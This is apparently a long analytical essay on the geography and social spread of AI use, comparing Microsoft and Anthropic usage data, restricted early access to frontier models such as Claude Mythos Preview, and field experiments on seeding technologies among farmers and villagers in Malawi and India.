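Misra, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies*, ranked the 35 most populous metropolitan areas by AI use. Washington came first, which they attributed to its federal, legal and consulting work. They also noted high use in Dallas, Houston, Miami and Atlanta, and concluded that high use was not limited to traditional technology hubs. Many of the lower-ranked areas were older industrial regions.

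California's average puts a rough limit on how far ahead the Bay Area could be. About a fifth of Californians live there. If the other four-fifths used AI at the national rate of 31.3%, the Bay Area's share would have to be

(34.1 − 0.8 × 31.3) / 0.2 ≈ 45%

This is only an illustration. The true figure would be lower if the rest of California is also ahead of the country, which seems likely for Los Angeles and San Diego, and higher if the rest of the state lags. But 45% is no more than the share in Washington County, Arkansas. The Bay Area could well be ahead of most of the country in the number of people who use AI, but these figures are hard to reconcile with a lead as large as a college town's.

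The Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie California AI Survey* (2025) found that more than half of employed Bay Area residents said AI had changed their career path, shifted their career focus or made them consider how AI might affect their prospects. Elsewhere in the state, majorities said AI had not affected their careers or plans. AI use was also higher in the Bay Area than in the rest of California.

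Since the rest of the state has the same government and laws, the survey avoids some of the differences that complicate comparisons between states, but it does not account for differences in jobs. Programmers in both San Francisco and San Diego have good reason to think about AI, even if they know nobody who builds it. Comparing people in the same job, such as programmers or nurses, would show whether living near the developers makes a further difference. The answers about careers also mix enthusiasm with worry. Someone who plans to leave graphic design because of AI would count as affected without having used it.

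### Why the two maps disagree

The table compares the two companies' figures for the five places that led in Claude use. The second column of numbers is each place's AI User Share divided by the national share, 31.3%, which puts it on the same scale as Anthropic's index. Virginia's share, 34.7%, is from Route Fifty.

| Place | Claude index, August 2025 | AI users relative to the US average, early 2026 | First figure divided by second |
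|---|---|---|---|
| District of Columbia | 3.8 | 1.30 | 2.9 |
| Utah | 3.8 | 1.15 | 3.3 |
| California | 2.1 | 1.09 | 1.9 |
| New York | 1.6 | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| Virginia | 1.6 | 1.11 | 1.4 |

California had 9% more AI users per head than the country as a whole, but more than twice as many Claude conversations per head. The last column shows roughly how many Claude conversations there were per AI user, relative to the national average. This depends on how many AI users chose Claude over its competitors and how many conversations each Claude user had. The user and conversation figures are some months apart, and if the states converged in the meantime, the true ratios for early 2026 would be lower.

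Microsoft's map therefore mainly measures how many people use AI, while Anthropic's also depends on how often they use it and whether they choose Claude. Somebody who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a month may count as a user in Microsoft's data but does not appear in Anthropic's. Somebody who consults Claude 30 times a day counts as one user for Microsoft and 30 conversations a day for Anthropic.

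Commuters explain some of the disagreement about Washington. Anthropic compares the number of conversations in the city with the number of people who live there, so commuters' conversations raise its figure. Microsoft starts with the percentage of its users in a place who use AI, so commuters change its figure only if they use AI more or less than residents do.

The contrast is consistent with the earlier expectation that contacts matter more for depth than for breadth, but a state's share of programmers could be a simpler explanation. Programmers use AI more often than other workers and prefer Claude, so a state with many of them will look much more unusual in Anthropic's data than in Microsoft's, regardless of whom its residents know. Utah also weakens the case for developer ties, since its ratio is much higher than that of California, where the developers are.

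### What the county map assumes

Neighbouring counties on Microsoft's map tend to have similar shades, as they would if people had passed AI on to friends across the county line. But the map would look smooth even if they had not, because the method makes it so. Many counties have too few Microsoft users for a reliable estimate, so Misra and colleagues filled in what was missing from other information. In simplified form, their model for county i is

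ln(μ_i / (1 − μ_i)) = α + βx_i + s_i + u_i + ε_i

Here μ_i is the share of users in the county who use AI, and α sets the national level. βx_i covers residents' ages and whether the county is urban, s_i is an effect shared by the whole state, and ε_i is noise. u_i makes each county resemble the counties it borders.

The less data a county has, the more its estimate depends on the other terms. A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows the effect. Suppose that the weight on a county's own data is n / (n + 200), where n is its number of observed users, and that the rest of the weight goes to its neighbours. A county with 50 users, of whom 10% use AI, gets a weight of 0.2. If the share among its neighbours is 30%, its estimate is

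0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%

The published figure for AI use in Harding County, New Mexico, which has 635 people, comes almost entirely from neighbouring counties, age and rurality. The model therefore produced most of the county's close resemblance to its neighbours, but a researcher who saw only the finished map might conclude that AI had spread there from next door. Misra and colleagues warn against reading the patterns as causes.

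To check their model, they removed each state in turn and predicted its counties from national relationships, using no information from the state or its neighbours. Across 1,602 large counties, these predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the full estimates and were wrong by an average of 2 percentage points. Age and urbanisation therefore seem to account for most of the differences between counties, which leaves limited room for ties to San Francisco to have an effect. There may be somewhat more room than the correlation suggests, because both sets of figures include the same adjustments for computers and broadband, which would make them agree more.

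In another check, the researchers hid blocks of adjoining counties in the five most populous states. Information from surrounding counties improved the predictions by 10% to 18% in California, Florida and Pennsylvania, but not in Texas or New York. If AI spread strongly from county to county, one would expect an improvement in all five states. The three improvements may also have causes other than influence between counties, since adjoining counties often share an industry or a university.

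In a separate analysis, AI use was also higher in counties with more employment in professional services, information, finance and health care, and lower in those with more manufacturing, farming, construction and mining. These differences remained after controls for age, income and urbanisation. They are consistent with the differences between occupations in the previous section, but county data cannot show whether the finance workers in a county or their neighbours were using AI.

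### The latest figures from other countries

Distance from San Francisco explains even less of the difference in AI use between countries. The United States builds most of the leading models but ranks only 21st in Microsoft's estimates of use. In Anthropic's first ranking by use per person, the leaders were Israel, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea, all thousands of miles from California.

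Microsoft reported in September 2026 that 18.8% of the world's working-age people used AI in the second quarter of the year, up from 17.8% in the first. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%, according to the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) adds that Ireland, France and Norway were approaching 50%, while the United States had reached 33.0%. South Korea gained the most, rising from 37.1% to 40.6%. The average was 28.8% in the richer countries of the "global North" and 16.2% in the "global South", and the gap had widened.

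Proximity to American developers does not explain Norway's lead over the United States. But Microsoft's figures do not rule out that ties to developers affect how intensively people use AI. A country could have many people who occasionally ask a chatbot a question and few who run agents all day.

The American figures also give a rough idea of how many years rural counties are behind. If metropolitan and rural counties follow logistic curves with the same growth rate b and both eventually reach 100%, then

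lag = (ln(m / (1 − m)) − ln(r / (1 − r))) / b

where m and r are the metropolitan and rural shares. With m = 32.9% and r = 16.2%, the numerator is 0.93. The rise in national use from 31.3%, which Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives for the first quarter, to 33.0% in the second implies a growth rate of about 0.31 a year. Rural counties would then be about three years behind. A single quarter is a weak basis for a growth rate, and the calculation assumes that rural use will eventually rise as high as use in cities. With only a third of people in the leading places using AI, it is too early to know whether it will.

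### A test with friendship data

Miles are a poor measure of social distance. A consultant in Washington may have more friends in San Francisco than a farmer 150 miles from it has, so the high use in Washington could be consistent with the social explanation after all. The Social Connectedness Index, which is based on Facebook friendships, could settle this. A researcher could combine it with county data on AI use and estimate

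y_c = α + β ln(S_c) + λP_c + γX_c + e_c

Here y_c is AI use in county c, in percent, and S_c is the county's Social Connectedness Index with the Bay Area, preferably measured before ChatGPT's release in 2022. P_c is the county's peer exposure, the friendship-weighted average of AI use in other counties. X_c contains other possible causes of AI use: income, education, age, occupations, industries, broadband, the presence of a college and distance in miles. e_c is the error term.

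The coefficient of interest is β. If β were 2 and two counties had the same jobs, incomes and peer exposure, AI use would be 2 × ln 2, or about 1.4, points higher in the one with twice the chance of friendship with the Bay Area. If β were close to zero and λ were clearly positive, AI use would seem to depend on having friends who use AI rather than on closeness to its developers. If both were zero after controlling for jobs and age, the differences on the map would reflect the jobs and ages of the people who live in each place.

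Microsoft's published county estimates are a bad choice for y_c in small counties, where the model has already mixed in AI use from neighbouring counties. The estimate of λ would then partly measure Microsoft's method. Using only the 1,602 large counties would be safer, and P_c should leave out any county that borders county c. The raw share of Microsoft users in each county who use AI would be better still.

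A positive β could still reflect homophily that the controls miss. Denver, which has many software workers but few developers of leading models, could serve as the comparison city. A stricter comparison would use Napa County, a wine-producing part of the Bay Area close to San Francisco. If friendships with Napa predicted AI use as well as friendships with San Francisco did, contact with AI developers would probably not explain the relationship.

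Timing could also help separate the effect of social connections from that of income or jobs. If well-connected counties learn about new tools sooner, their lead should widen in the weeks after a major release, then narrow as the news reaches everyone. A lead due to richer residents or more suitable jobs would follow releases less closely, although programmers everywhere might also try a new coding model first. The researcher would therefore want to track use within occupations, and to measure how heavily people use AI, for instance by how many hours their agents run, as well as how many people use it. California stands out for heavy use, which Microsoft's count of users would miss.

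To test whether friends in other counties influence AI use, researchers need something that raises use in one place for reasons unrelated to the other. Suppose a university buys an AI subscription for each of its 30,000 students, who come from all over the country. If AI use then rose among older adults in the distant counties with the most friendships to that college town, and had not been rising faster there beforehand, the most likely explanation would be that the students had told people at home. This would be good evidence of peer exposure, but it wouldn't test the effect of developer ties. The nearest equivalent for those would be an AI company opening a large office in a city it had chosen for its rents or tax rates.

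## AI models offered first to selected organisations

Most of the AI tools discussed so far were on sale to anyone or came free from an employer, so social ties could affect only whether people chose to use them. In 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered some of their most capable models only to organisations they selected, at least at first. Even a firm that wanted one of these models and had the money and staff to use it might not get it.

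Offering a model first to selected organisations supports the claim about closeness to developers only if closeness helps a firm get early access. A developer may select organisations by need, choosing those whose weaknesses would hurt the most people, or it may choose those it already knows and does business with.

### Project Glasswing

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026), the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to a group of organisations that would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software and in open-source software. It did not plan to put the model on general sale.

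The company named 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free use. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

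Anthropic argued that it matters who gets a model first, because the abilities that make it dangerous if misused also make it valuable for repairing software. It also argued that other developers would soon have similar models, and that some might not handle them safely. Defenders with a head start could fix flaws before attackers found them. Flynn (2026) makes the same case for Google's restricted programme in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, saying it is meant to give defenders "a vital adaptation window". A short list of members might be enough, because when the maintainers of Linux repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including firms that have never used the model.

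On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, from more than 15 countries, and gave a more precise criterion for selecting them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

A week later the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Separate AI systems screen requests to it and pass those about hacking, and most of those about biology and chemistry, to an older and weaker model. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Members of Project Glasswing could move to Mythos 5, the same model without the restrictions on hacking. Their exclusive access therefore lasted 63 days from the announcement for most kinds of work, or closer to three months for the partners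 that had started early, and it continued for security work.

The public soon lost access to the new model when the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in mid-June. Anthropic restored access about two weeks later, according to Fortune (2026). OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order* reports that some early members of Project Glasswing, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, could still use Mythos Preview in the meantime. Early selection therefore remained an advantage even after the general release.

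### Shorter restrictions at Google and a new pause at Anthropic

Google limited two models to selected organisations for less than two weeks each. It offered Gemini 4 Argon first to approved security partners, then did the same with Gemini 4 Carbon, which had just taken first place in an independent ranking of models (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). Google later released Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

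| Model | Selected organisations | General release | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, followed by Fable 5 | 7 April | 9 June | 63 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 13 October | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | 10 November | 13 |

Google announced the two models 28 days apart. At that pace, its partners would have exclusive access to a model nearly half the time, although each exclusive period would last less than two weeks.

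In November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei wrote that it did so because its systems for detecting misuse "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Selected organisations could still get new models during such a pause, and Anthropic's access programme for security professionals covers new models. Those organisations' lead could grow the longer the safeguards take.

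### Organisations that had to wait

Critics can object that releasing models this way favours large, well-connected firms, and much of the evidence concerns banks. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank with access at first, according to S&P Global. Ten days after the announcement, Bloomberg Government's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that the owner of the payments company Paytm and two other Indian firms, Razorpay and Pine Labs, were asking to test their systems with the model. British banks still had no arrangement for access in late May, and a vice chair of the US Federal Reserve said that "banks of all sizes" were concerned about access, according to GARP, an association of risk managers.

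Governments also had to ask for access. Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow* reports that the European Commission wanted European banks to be able to test their defences with the model, amid fears that American firms would learn of weaknesses first. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was the first EU body to gain access, almost eight weeks after the launch, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that its first group had included few organisations from the power, water, health care and communications sectors.

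These complaints describe risks rather than damage that has already occurred. A bank outside the group still benefits when a member repairs software they both use, but it cannot use the model to search its own payment system for flaws. Security companies without access may face the greatest commercial disadvantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had the model while many of their competitors did not, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raised the possibility that firms with access would build products that others could not match. Axios also pointed out that selective access suits the developers, who can earn money from dangerous capabilities while keeping them from the public. OpenAI was already offering vetted defenders a version of its GPT-5.5 model with fewer guardrails.

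Anthropic has since limited this advantage. Firms in its programme may use the model on their own systems, but they need separate approval to do security work for customers and cannot yet build the model into products they sell.

Organisations without early access may have missed less than they feared. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples of flaws with smaller, publicly available models. However, a flaw is easier to find after somebody else has announced it. The article also argues that decisions about releasing models like Anthropic's are too important for one company to make alone, an objection that would hold even if Anthropic had chosen its partners perfectly.

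### Need, trust and acquaintance

The need for early access explains why many of the organisations were on the first list. Billions of people depend on software from Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux project, so a flaw in that software could do enormous harm. Google also competes directly with Anthropic, so favouritism is unlikely to explain its inclusion.

But need does not explain the order in which organisations received access. A water company or hospital supplier that met the criterion in June had presumably met it in April. One difference is that Amazon, Google and Microsoft already sold Claude through their cloud services, so Anthropic dealt with them regularly. Another is that large technology companies have the engineers to act on what the model finds. By June, Anthropic thought the main obstacle to better security had become checking and repairing flaws rather than finding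 them. A small utility that received a list of 500 flaws might not have had anyone to fix them.

Trust makes it even harder to tell whether an organisation got early access because it needed the model or because the developer knew it. A developer that fears misuse must judge whether an applicant is honest and can protect the model from theft, which is easier with a company it already knows. Security concerns therefore give the developer a reason to use acquaintance as a way of vetting applicants. An equally deserving organisation that the developer does not know waits just as long, whatever the developer's motive.

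The payments company Stripe tested Fable 5 before its public release. Stripe's co-founder John Collison had interviewed Amodei on his podcast the year before. But Stripe also has a single codebase of 50 million lines, where the model took a day to make a change that would have taken a team more than two months. Any AI company would want a test like that, so Stripe might well have received early access even if the two men had never met.

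Applying has since become more formal. To join Google's programme, an organisation must contact its Google Cloud account team, and Google then checks its background, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Applicants therefore need a relationship with Google, but they can form one by becoming a customer, and it is with sales staff rather than the people who build the models. The programme had more than 650 partners by September.

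The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has an online application form, and Anthropic aims to answer within seven business days. It may refuse an application if, for example, the work is not mainly defensive or it cannot confirm the applicant's identity. Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest of the three tiers. Anthropic reviews every new applicant for the highest tier in depth with the US government, but members of Project Glasswing, whom it chose in the spring, keep their access to current models without a new review.

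The evidence best supports the view that Anthropic selected organisations by need from among those it could easily vet, with existing business relationships probably affecting who came first. There is no evidence that anyone got access through a friendship with an employee. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying for access, so many of them evidently believed that contact with the company would help, but it did not report whether those that lobbied did better than those that did not. To find out, a researcher would need the full list of applicants, the dates of their requests and Anthropic's answers, and a record of their earlier dealings with the company. If firms with earlier dealings got access sooner than equally critical firms without them, and their security was no better, acquaintance would be the likely reason.

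### How long a lead can last

A developer cannot keep a capability exclusive for long if others can build it too. Exclusivity ends at the latest when an open-weight model has the same capability, because anyone can download and run such a model. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. It therefore roughly matched the best models on public sale in early September, when Fable 5 had been out for almost three months. On this measure, a firm never admitted to Anthropic's Project Glasswing could by December download a model about as capable, for general purposes, as the one Glasswing members received in April.

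The lag starts when a comparable model goes on public sale, so

time until a downloadable equivalent = time until public release + open-weight lag

This gives a wait of about five months for Mythos Preview (two plus three) and about three and a half months for Carbon. Most firms do not have to wait that long, because the public release is enough for them. The open-weight lag matters to firms that the developer still refuses access.

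The lead in security lasts longer. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. An open-weight equivalent would therefore arrive in October or November if the lag is counted from the launch of Project Glasswing, or in December or January if it is counted from the release of Fable 5. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or 8 to 14 months after the project's launch. Project members might thus have had an advantage in finding flaws for between half a year and a little over a year.

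Restricting access to a model may lengthen the time other developers take to catch up. Some catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and they cannot do this without access to the stronger model. Fable 5 also has safeguards to detect distillation attempts. Lags measured for models sold to the public may therefore underestimate the lag for models available to only a few organisations.

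### Models that only their developers can use

A developer's own employees get its models before any partner does. When Google announced Carbon, it said its teams had seen the model "run for days", and the head of its coding product Antigravity said colleagues were using Carbon on their hardest tasks.

The value of this access is clearer at Anthropic itself, where protein designers using Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design by about ten times and found strong drug candidates for 9 of the 14 proteins they targeted. When Fable 5 went on sale, it passed most biology questions to the weaker model, and Anthropic planned to give only a small number of outside researchers access at first, because the same skills could help somebody design a dangerous virus. But an equally careful university biologist could not do the same work that summer without Anthropic's permission, so closeness to the developer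 mattered here, through employment rather than friendship.

The public record does not show how long such leads usually last. The open-weight lag is counted from public release, so it does not include them. If a company uses a model internally for two months before selling it, outsiders who rely on downloadable models are about five months behind its staff rather than three.

Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the next one, and Amodei wants a law that would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Such a wait would slow AI research but would not by itself stop a company's biologists or salespeople from using the model. If a company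 postpones a general release but lets its employees use the model, their lead grows by the length of the delay.

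## Field experiments that spread a technology through chosen people

Anthropic and Google chose the first users of their restricted models mainly for security reasons. Governments and charities often choose a technology's first users based on their contacts. They train or equip a few people and hope that others will learn from them. Researchers call this seeding. If adoption spreads through contacts, a good choice of first users should speed it up. Economists have studied this in more than a thousand villages in Malawi and India, mostly by randomly assigning villages to different ways of choosing the first users.

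### Simple and complex contagion

The best people to choose depend on how much persuasion everyone else needs. In simple contagion, one informed contact is enough. In complex contagion, a person needs several. Both fit a threshold model, in which a person learns about a technology once

number of informed contacts ≥ k

where k is 1 for simple contagion and 2 or more for complex contagion.

Suppose ten farmers, numbered 1 to 10, live along a road, and each talks only to the two nearest farmers on either side. An agency can afford to train two of the ten.

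| Trained farmers | Simple contagion (k = 1) | Complex contagion (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 (apart) | Everyone learns in one round | Nobody else ever learns |
| 5 and 6 (together) | Everyone learns in two rounds | Everyone learns in four rounds |

Together, farmers 3 and 8 can reach everyone, but they have no contact in common, so nobody hears from both. Farmers 5 and 6 are both in touch with farmers 4 and 7, who learn in the first round. Farmer 3 then knows two informed people (4 and 5), and the knowledge spreads along the road in both directions. If the agency picked two farmers at random, the knowledge would not spread at all a third of the time under complex contagion. With 100 farmers along the road, this would happen 92% of the time.

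### Pit planting in Malawi

Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, used both models to choose which farmers in Malawi to train first. The technology was pit planting, or sowing maize in shallow pits that hold water. Only 9 of 4,004 farmers had used it the year before, although it raised yields by an estimated 44% for the farmers trained in the experiment. Many of Malawi's agricultural extension agents cover 30 to 50 villages or more, so they train a few farmers and rely on them to teach the rest.

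Interviewers mapped the networks of 200 villages by visiting more than 80% of households and asking whom they consulted about farming. Two households counted as linked if either named the other. For 150 of the villages, the researchers then simulated four years of spread and picked the two farmers who would inform the most people. In 50 of these villages the simulation used a threshold of about one, and in another 50 it used a threshold of about two. In the third 50 it used the threshold of two but assumed that people who lived close together were linked, which is much cheaper than a survey. In the remaining 50 villages, extension agents chose the two farmers as they normally would.

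| Method of choosing the two farmers | Their average number of contacts | Villages where somebody else had adopted by year 3 | Adoption rate in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex contagion model | 17 and 13 | 85% | 11% |
| Simple contagion model | 17 and 7 | 73% | 8% |
| Distance between homes | 9 and 6 | 73% | 9% |
| Extension agent | 13 and 10 | 54% | 7.5% |

The choice of which farmers to train clearly affected whether pit planting spread. In nearly half of the villages where agents chose, the survey found that no one besides the trained farmers had adopted it after three years. The differences in adoption rates are less certain. In the second year, adoption was about 7.4% under both contagion models and 3.8% where agents chose. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences in the third year could be. Even under the best method, almost nine in ten farmers did not adopt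 pit planting.

The experiment also provides good evidence of contagion between individuals. The researchers knew whom each model would have picked in every village, including villages where those people received no training. They could therefore compare farmers who had the same number of friends picked by the models. Random assignment alone determined whether those friends were trained, so homophily cannot explain a difference between these farmers. In the first year, farmers with two trained friends were 6.2 percentage points more likely to know how to plant in pits. Among farmers with no link to a trained farmer, 5.7% knew how. One trained friend made no detectable difference. In the second year, two trained friends raised adoption by 3.9 points and one raised it by 1.2, though the difference between these effects could be due to chance.

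In an early version of the study, Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2018) concluded that most farmers needed to learn from several people. In the published version, they say only that the results are consistent with this for many farmers. That caution is justified, because villages that used the complex model did not do significantly better overall than those that used the simple one, although they did where few farmers had ever tried pit planting. The pairs chosen with the complex model also had about 31 contacts between them, compared with 23 for the pairs chosen with the simple model, so they might have reached more people even if farmers needed to learn from only one person. But the pairs chosen by distance had the fewest contacts and still seem to have done better than the pairs chosen by the agents. They tended to be close to each other in the network, which would help if farmers needed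 to learn from several people, but the agents may also have chosen badly for some other reason.

Beaman and colleagues attribute the threshold to the difficulty of learning about a new method. A farmer has to spend time asking and may have to reveal her ignorance, so she will ask only if enough people can tell her something that might change her mind. The threshold is higher when the expected benefit is small or when one person's results predict that benefit poorly, which matches the earlier calculation for hybrid corn.

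### Who persuades, and whether to pay them

A well-connected farmer may still fail to persuade others. In *Social Learning and Incentives for Experimentation and Communication*, BenYishay and Mobarak (2019) compared three kinds of teacher in 168 other villages in Malawi. Some villages relied on the government's extension workers, some on "lead farmers", who were educated and could afford to experiment, and some on "peer farmers", whose circumstances were like those of most people in the village. The researchers offered a random subset of each group a small performance-based reward. According to *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials, only about 12% of farmers had heard of pit planting beforehand, and 85% of those who did not use it blamed a lack of information.

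Farmers were persuaded most by teachers whose conditions were most like their own, and rewards for peer farmers had the largest effect on adoption. A farmer with little land learns more from seeing pits work on a small plot than on a rich neighbour's land. Rewards matter because most of the benefit of a teacher's work goes to others.

Peer farmers may have done better partly because there were more of them. Each village had five, whereas the ministry normally trains one lead farmer. If the experiment followed that practice, villagers could hear from several peer farmers but only one lead farmer. That would matter under complex contagion, in which people adopt something only after hearing about it from more than one person.

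This experiment is relevant to the claim about AI developers because extension workers are the villagers' link to agricultural research. The extension workers knew more about pit planting than the peer farmers did, but peer farmers who had a reason to teach were more effective. The phone study had a similar result.

### News or endorsement

A friend who has adopted something may influence others by telling them it exists or by making it look worthwhile. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2013), in *The Diffusion of Microfinance*, tried to separate the two. They studied 43 villages in Karnataka, India, where a lender was about to offer small loans. Six months before the lender arrived, they asked villagers about 12 kinds of relationship, such as who visited whose home and who lent whom rice. The lender then explained the loans to teachers, shopkeepers and other local leaders, and asked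 them to tell others.

In the researchers' model, every informed household may tell each of its neighbours in each round of conversation. The estimated chance is 35% if the household has taken a loan and 5% if it has not. A household that has just heard of the loans joins with probability p, where

ln(p / (1 − p)) = βX + λF

X describes the household, and F is the share who had joined among the friends who told the household about the loans. If λ is positive, friends' decisions act as an endorsement.

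People whose friends borrow are more likely to hear about the loans, so the researchers had to distinguish that effect from endorsement. A household with more informed friends is more likely to hear. This table shows a household's chance of having heard after seven rounds if its only informed friends are local leaders.

| Number of friends who are leaders | If all of them borrow | If none of them borrows |
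|---|---|---|
| One | 95% | 30% |
| Four | Almost 100% | 76% |

If friends passed on only news, their borrowing would make a large difference to a household with one informed friend but much less difference to a household with four, which would probably hear the news anyway. Their borrowing would still make a large difference to households with many informed friends if endorsement mattered.

The estimate of λ, the endorsement effect, was −0.20 with a standard error of 0.15, so there was no sign of endorsement. Households seem to have needed to hear about the loans and then to have decided for themselves. Households that had turned down the loans still told others about them, and because there were so many of these households, the news they spread accounted for about a third of eventual borrowing.

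The lender did not choose its leaders at random, so homophily could affect these results. But homophily would normally make friends' decisions look more alike and raise the estimate of λ, so the lack of a positive estimate is more convincing. The model also roughly predicted how borrowing grew over time in each village, although the researchers had not used that growth to estimate the model.

They then asked which leaders spread the news best. Their measure, diffusion centrality, is the expected number of times that people hear a piece of news that starts with person i and circulates for T rounds:

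DC_i = Σ_j (W + W² + … + W^T)_ij

W is a table of the chances that each person tells each other person in one round. Its square covers news that travels through one intermediary, its cube through two, and so on. If the chance is 20% for every pair of friends and news lasts two rounds, a woman whose ten friends each have four friends scores 0.2 × 10 + 0.04 × 40 = 3.6, while a woman whose five friends each have 20 friends scores 0.2 × 5 + 0.04 × 100 = 5. In Karnataka, borrowing was about 11 percentage points higher in villages whose leaders were near the top on this measure than in villages whose leaders were near the bottom. The leaders' number of friends did not usefully predict borrowing.

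### Asking villagers who spreads news

Mapping a network is slow and expensive, so the same four economists tried asking people whom to choose. *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (2019) describes two experiments. In Karnataka, the researchers told three or five households in each of 213 villages about a free raffle that anyone could enter by phone. Depending on the village, they chose random households, the households of village elders, or the households of people whom other villagers had named as good at spreading news. Villages averaged 8.1 calls with random households, 6.9 with elders and 11.7 with the people named by other villagers.

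Chance could explain the difference between the villages assigned to named people and those assigned to random households (p = 0.19). Villagers had also named some of the random households, which makes the comparison less clear. Villages where the news reached at least one named person had 65% more calls than the others, and that result is more precise (p = 0.04).

The other experiment covered 521 villages in the state of Haryana, where childhood vaccination rates were low. The researchers asked 17 households in a village to name people who fit a description, such as being known for spreading news, then recruited the six with the most nominations to tell others about monthly vaccination camps. An average of 23 children attended each camp when the six were known for spreading news, compared with 18 when they were randomly chosen household heads, and the advantage lasted all year. When the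 researchers asked villagers to name people they trusted, the increase was about two children, too small to distinguish from no increase.

Villagers can give useful answers even though they know little about who is friends with whom. Banerjee and colleagues show that a person could rank others by diffusion centrality just by counting how often she hears news that began with each of them. The Malawi researchers' simulations suggest that with about seven interviews in a village, an extension agent could get 84% to 90% of the gains from choosing the best pair.

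### A few more random people

All this effort may be unnecessary when one contact is enough. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2018), in *Just a Few Seeds More*, asked how many extra people an agency would have to choose at random to match the best possible choice. Their simplest example is a network in which one central person knows n others, who do not know each other, and each informed person passes on the news to each contact with probability one half. Starting with the central person informs about n/2 people. Starting with x random people informs about

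(n/2) × (1 − (1/2)^x)

because the news spreads unless all x of them fail to tell the central person. One random person achieves half of the best result on average, and six achieve 98% of it. Central people have many contacts, so a random choice will probably include some of those contacts. In simulations with data from the Indian microfinance villages, 11 random people did almost as well as 10 central ones. By contrast, one estimate put the cost of surveying the networks of 120 Indian villages at $190,000. The version that Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025) published adds that where a few extra people cannot match the best choice, even the best choice does not spread the news far.

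They also state that the result does not hold under a threshold model. In the example of farmers along a road, two trained neighbours are enough however long the road is. Random choices work only if two of them are within four places of each other. To have an even chance of this, the agency would need to train about 5 random farmers out of 100, but 42 out of 10,000. *Influence maximization under limited network information* (2022) found in simulations of complex contagion that extra random people could not make up for even a little knowledge of the network. Many real cases lie between the two models, because one contact is sometimes enough to persuade someone. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024) found that in tightly knit networks, choosing neighbours as first users works better when a single contact seldom persuades, and choosing scattered people works better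 when it often does.

The field evidence against choosing people at random is weaker than its supporters suggest. In some Haryana villages, Banerjee and colleagues also texted vaccination reminders to an average of 34 or 68 families. The reminders had no detectable effect, which the researchers take as evidence that informing many people is no substitute for choosing a few good ones. But the six recruits had agreed to spread the word and received phone calls as well as texts, while the families received only reminders about their own children.

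In Malawi, a simulation of simple contagion predicted that 85% of the villages where agents chose the people to spread pit planting would have another adopter by the second year, but only 42% did. In the simulation, everyone who learns about pit planting adopts it. Some farmers may have learned about it from one friend and decided that digging pits was too much work.

### What applies to AI

News about AI spreads with little help from chosen people, so the microfinance and raffle results are relevant mainly to new or obscure tools. Learning to give an agent a week's work is more like learning pit planting, because one colleague's success may depend a lot on luck or on an unusually suitable task.

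If such uses spread by complex contagion, companies should train several people in the same team. Suppose a firm has 20 teams of ten, a budget to train 20 people, and employees who each need two informed teammates before they learn. If it trains one person in each team, nobody else will learn. If it trains two people in each of ten teams, all 100 members of those teams will. Under simple contagion, where one informed teammate is enough, training one person per team would eventually reach all 200 employees. A cautious firm could begin with pairs, since the use would spread through their own teams either way.

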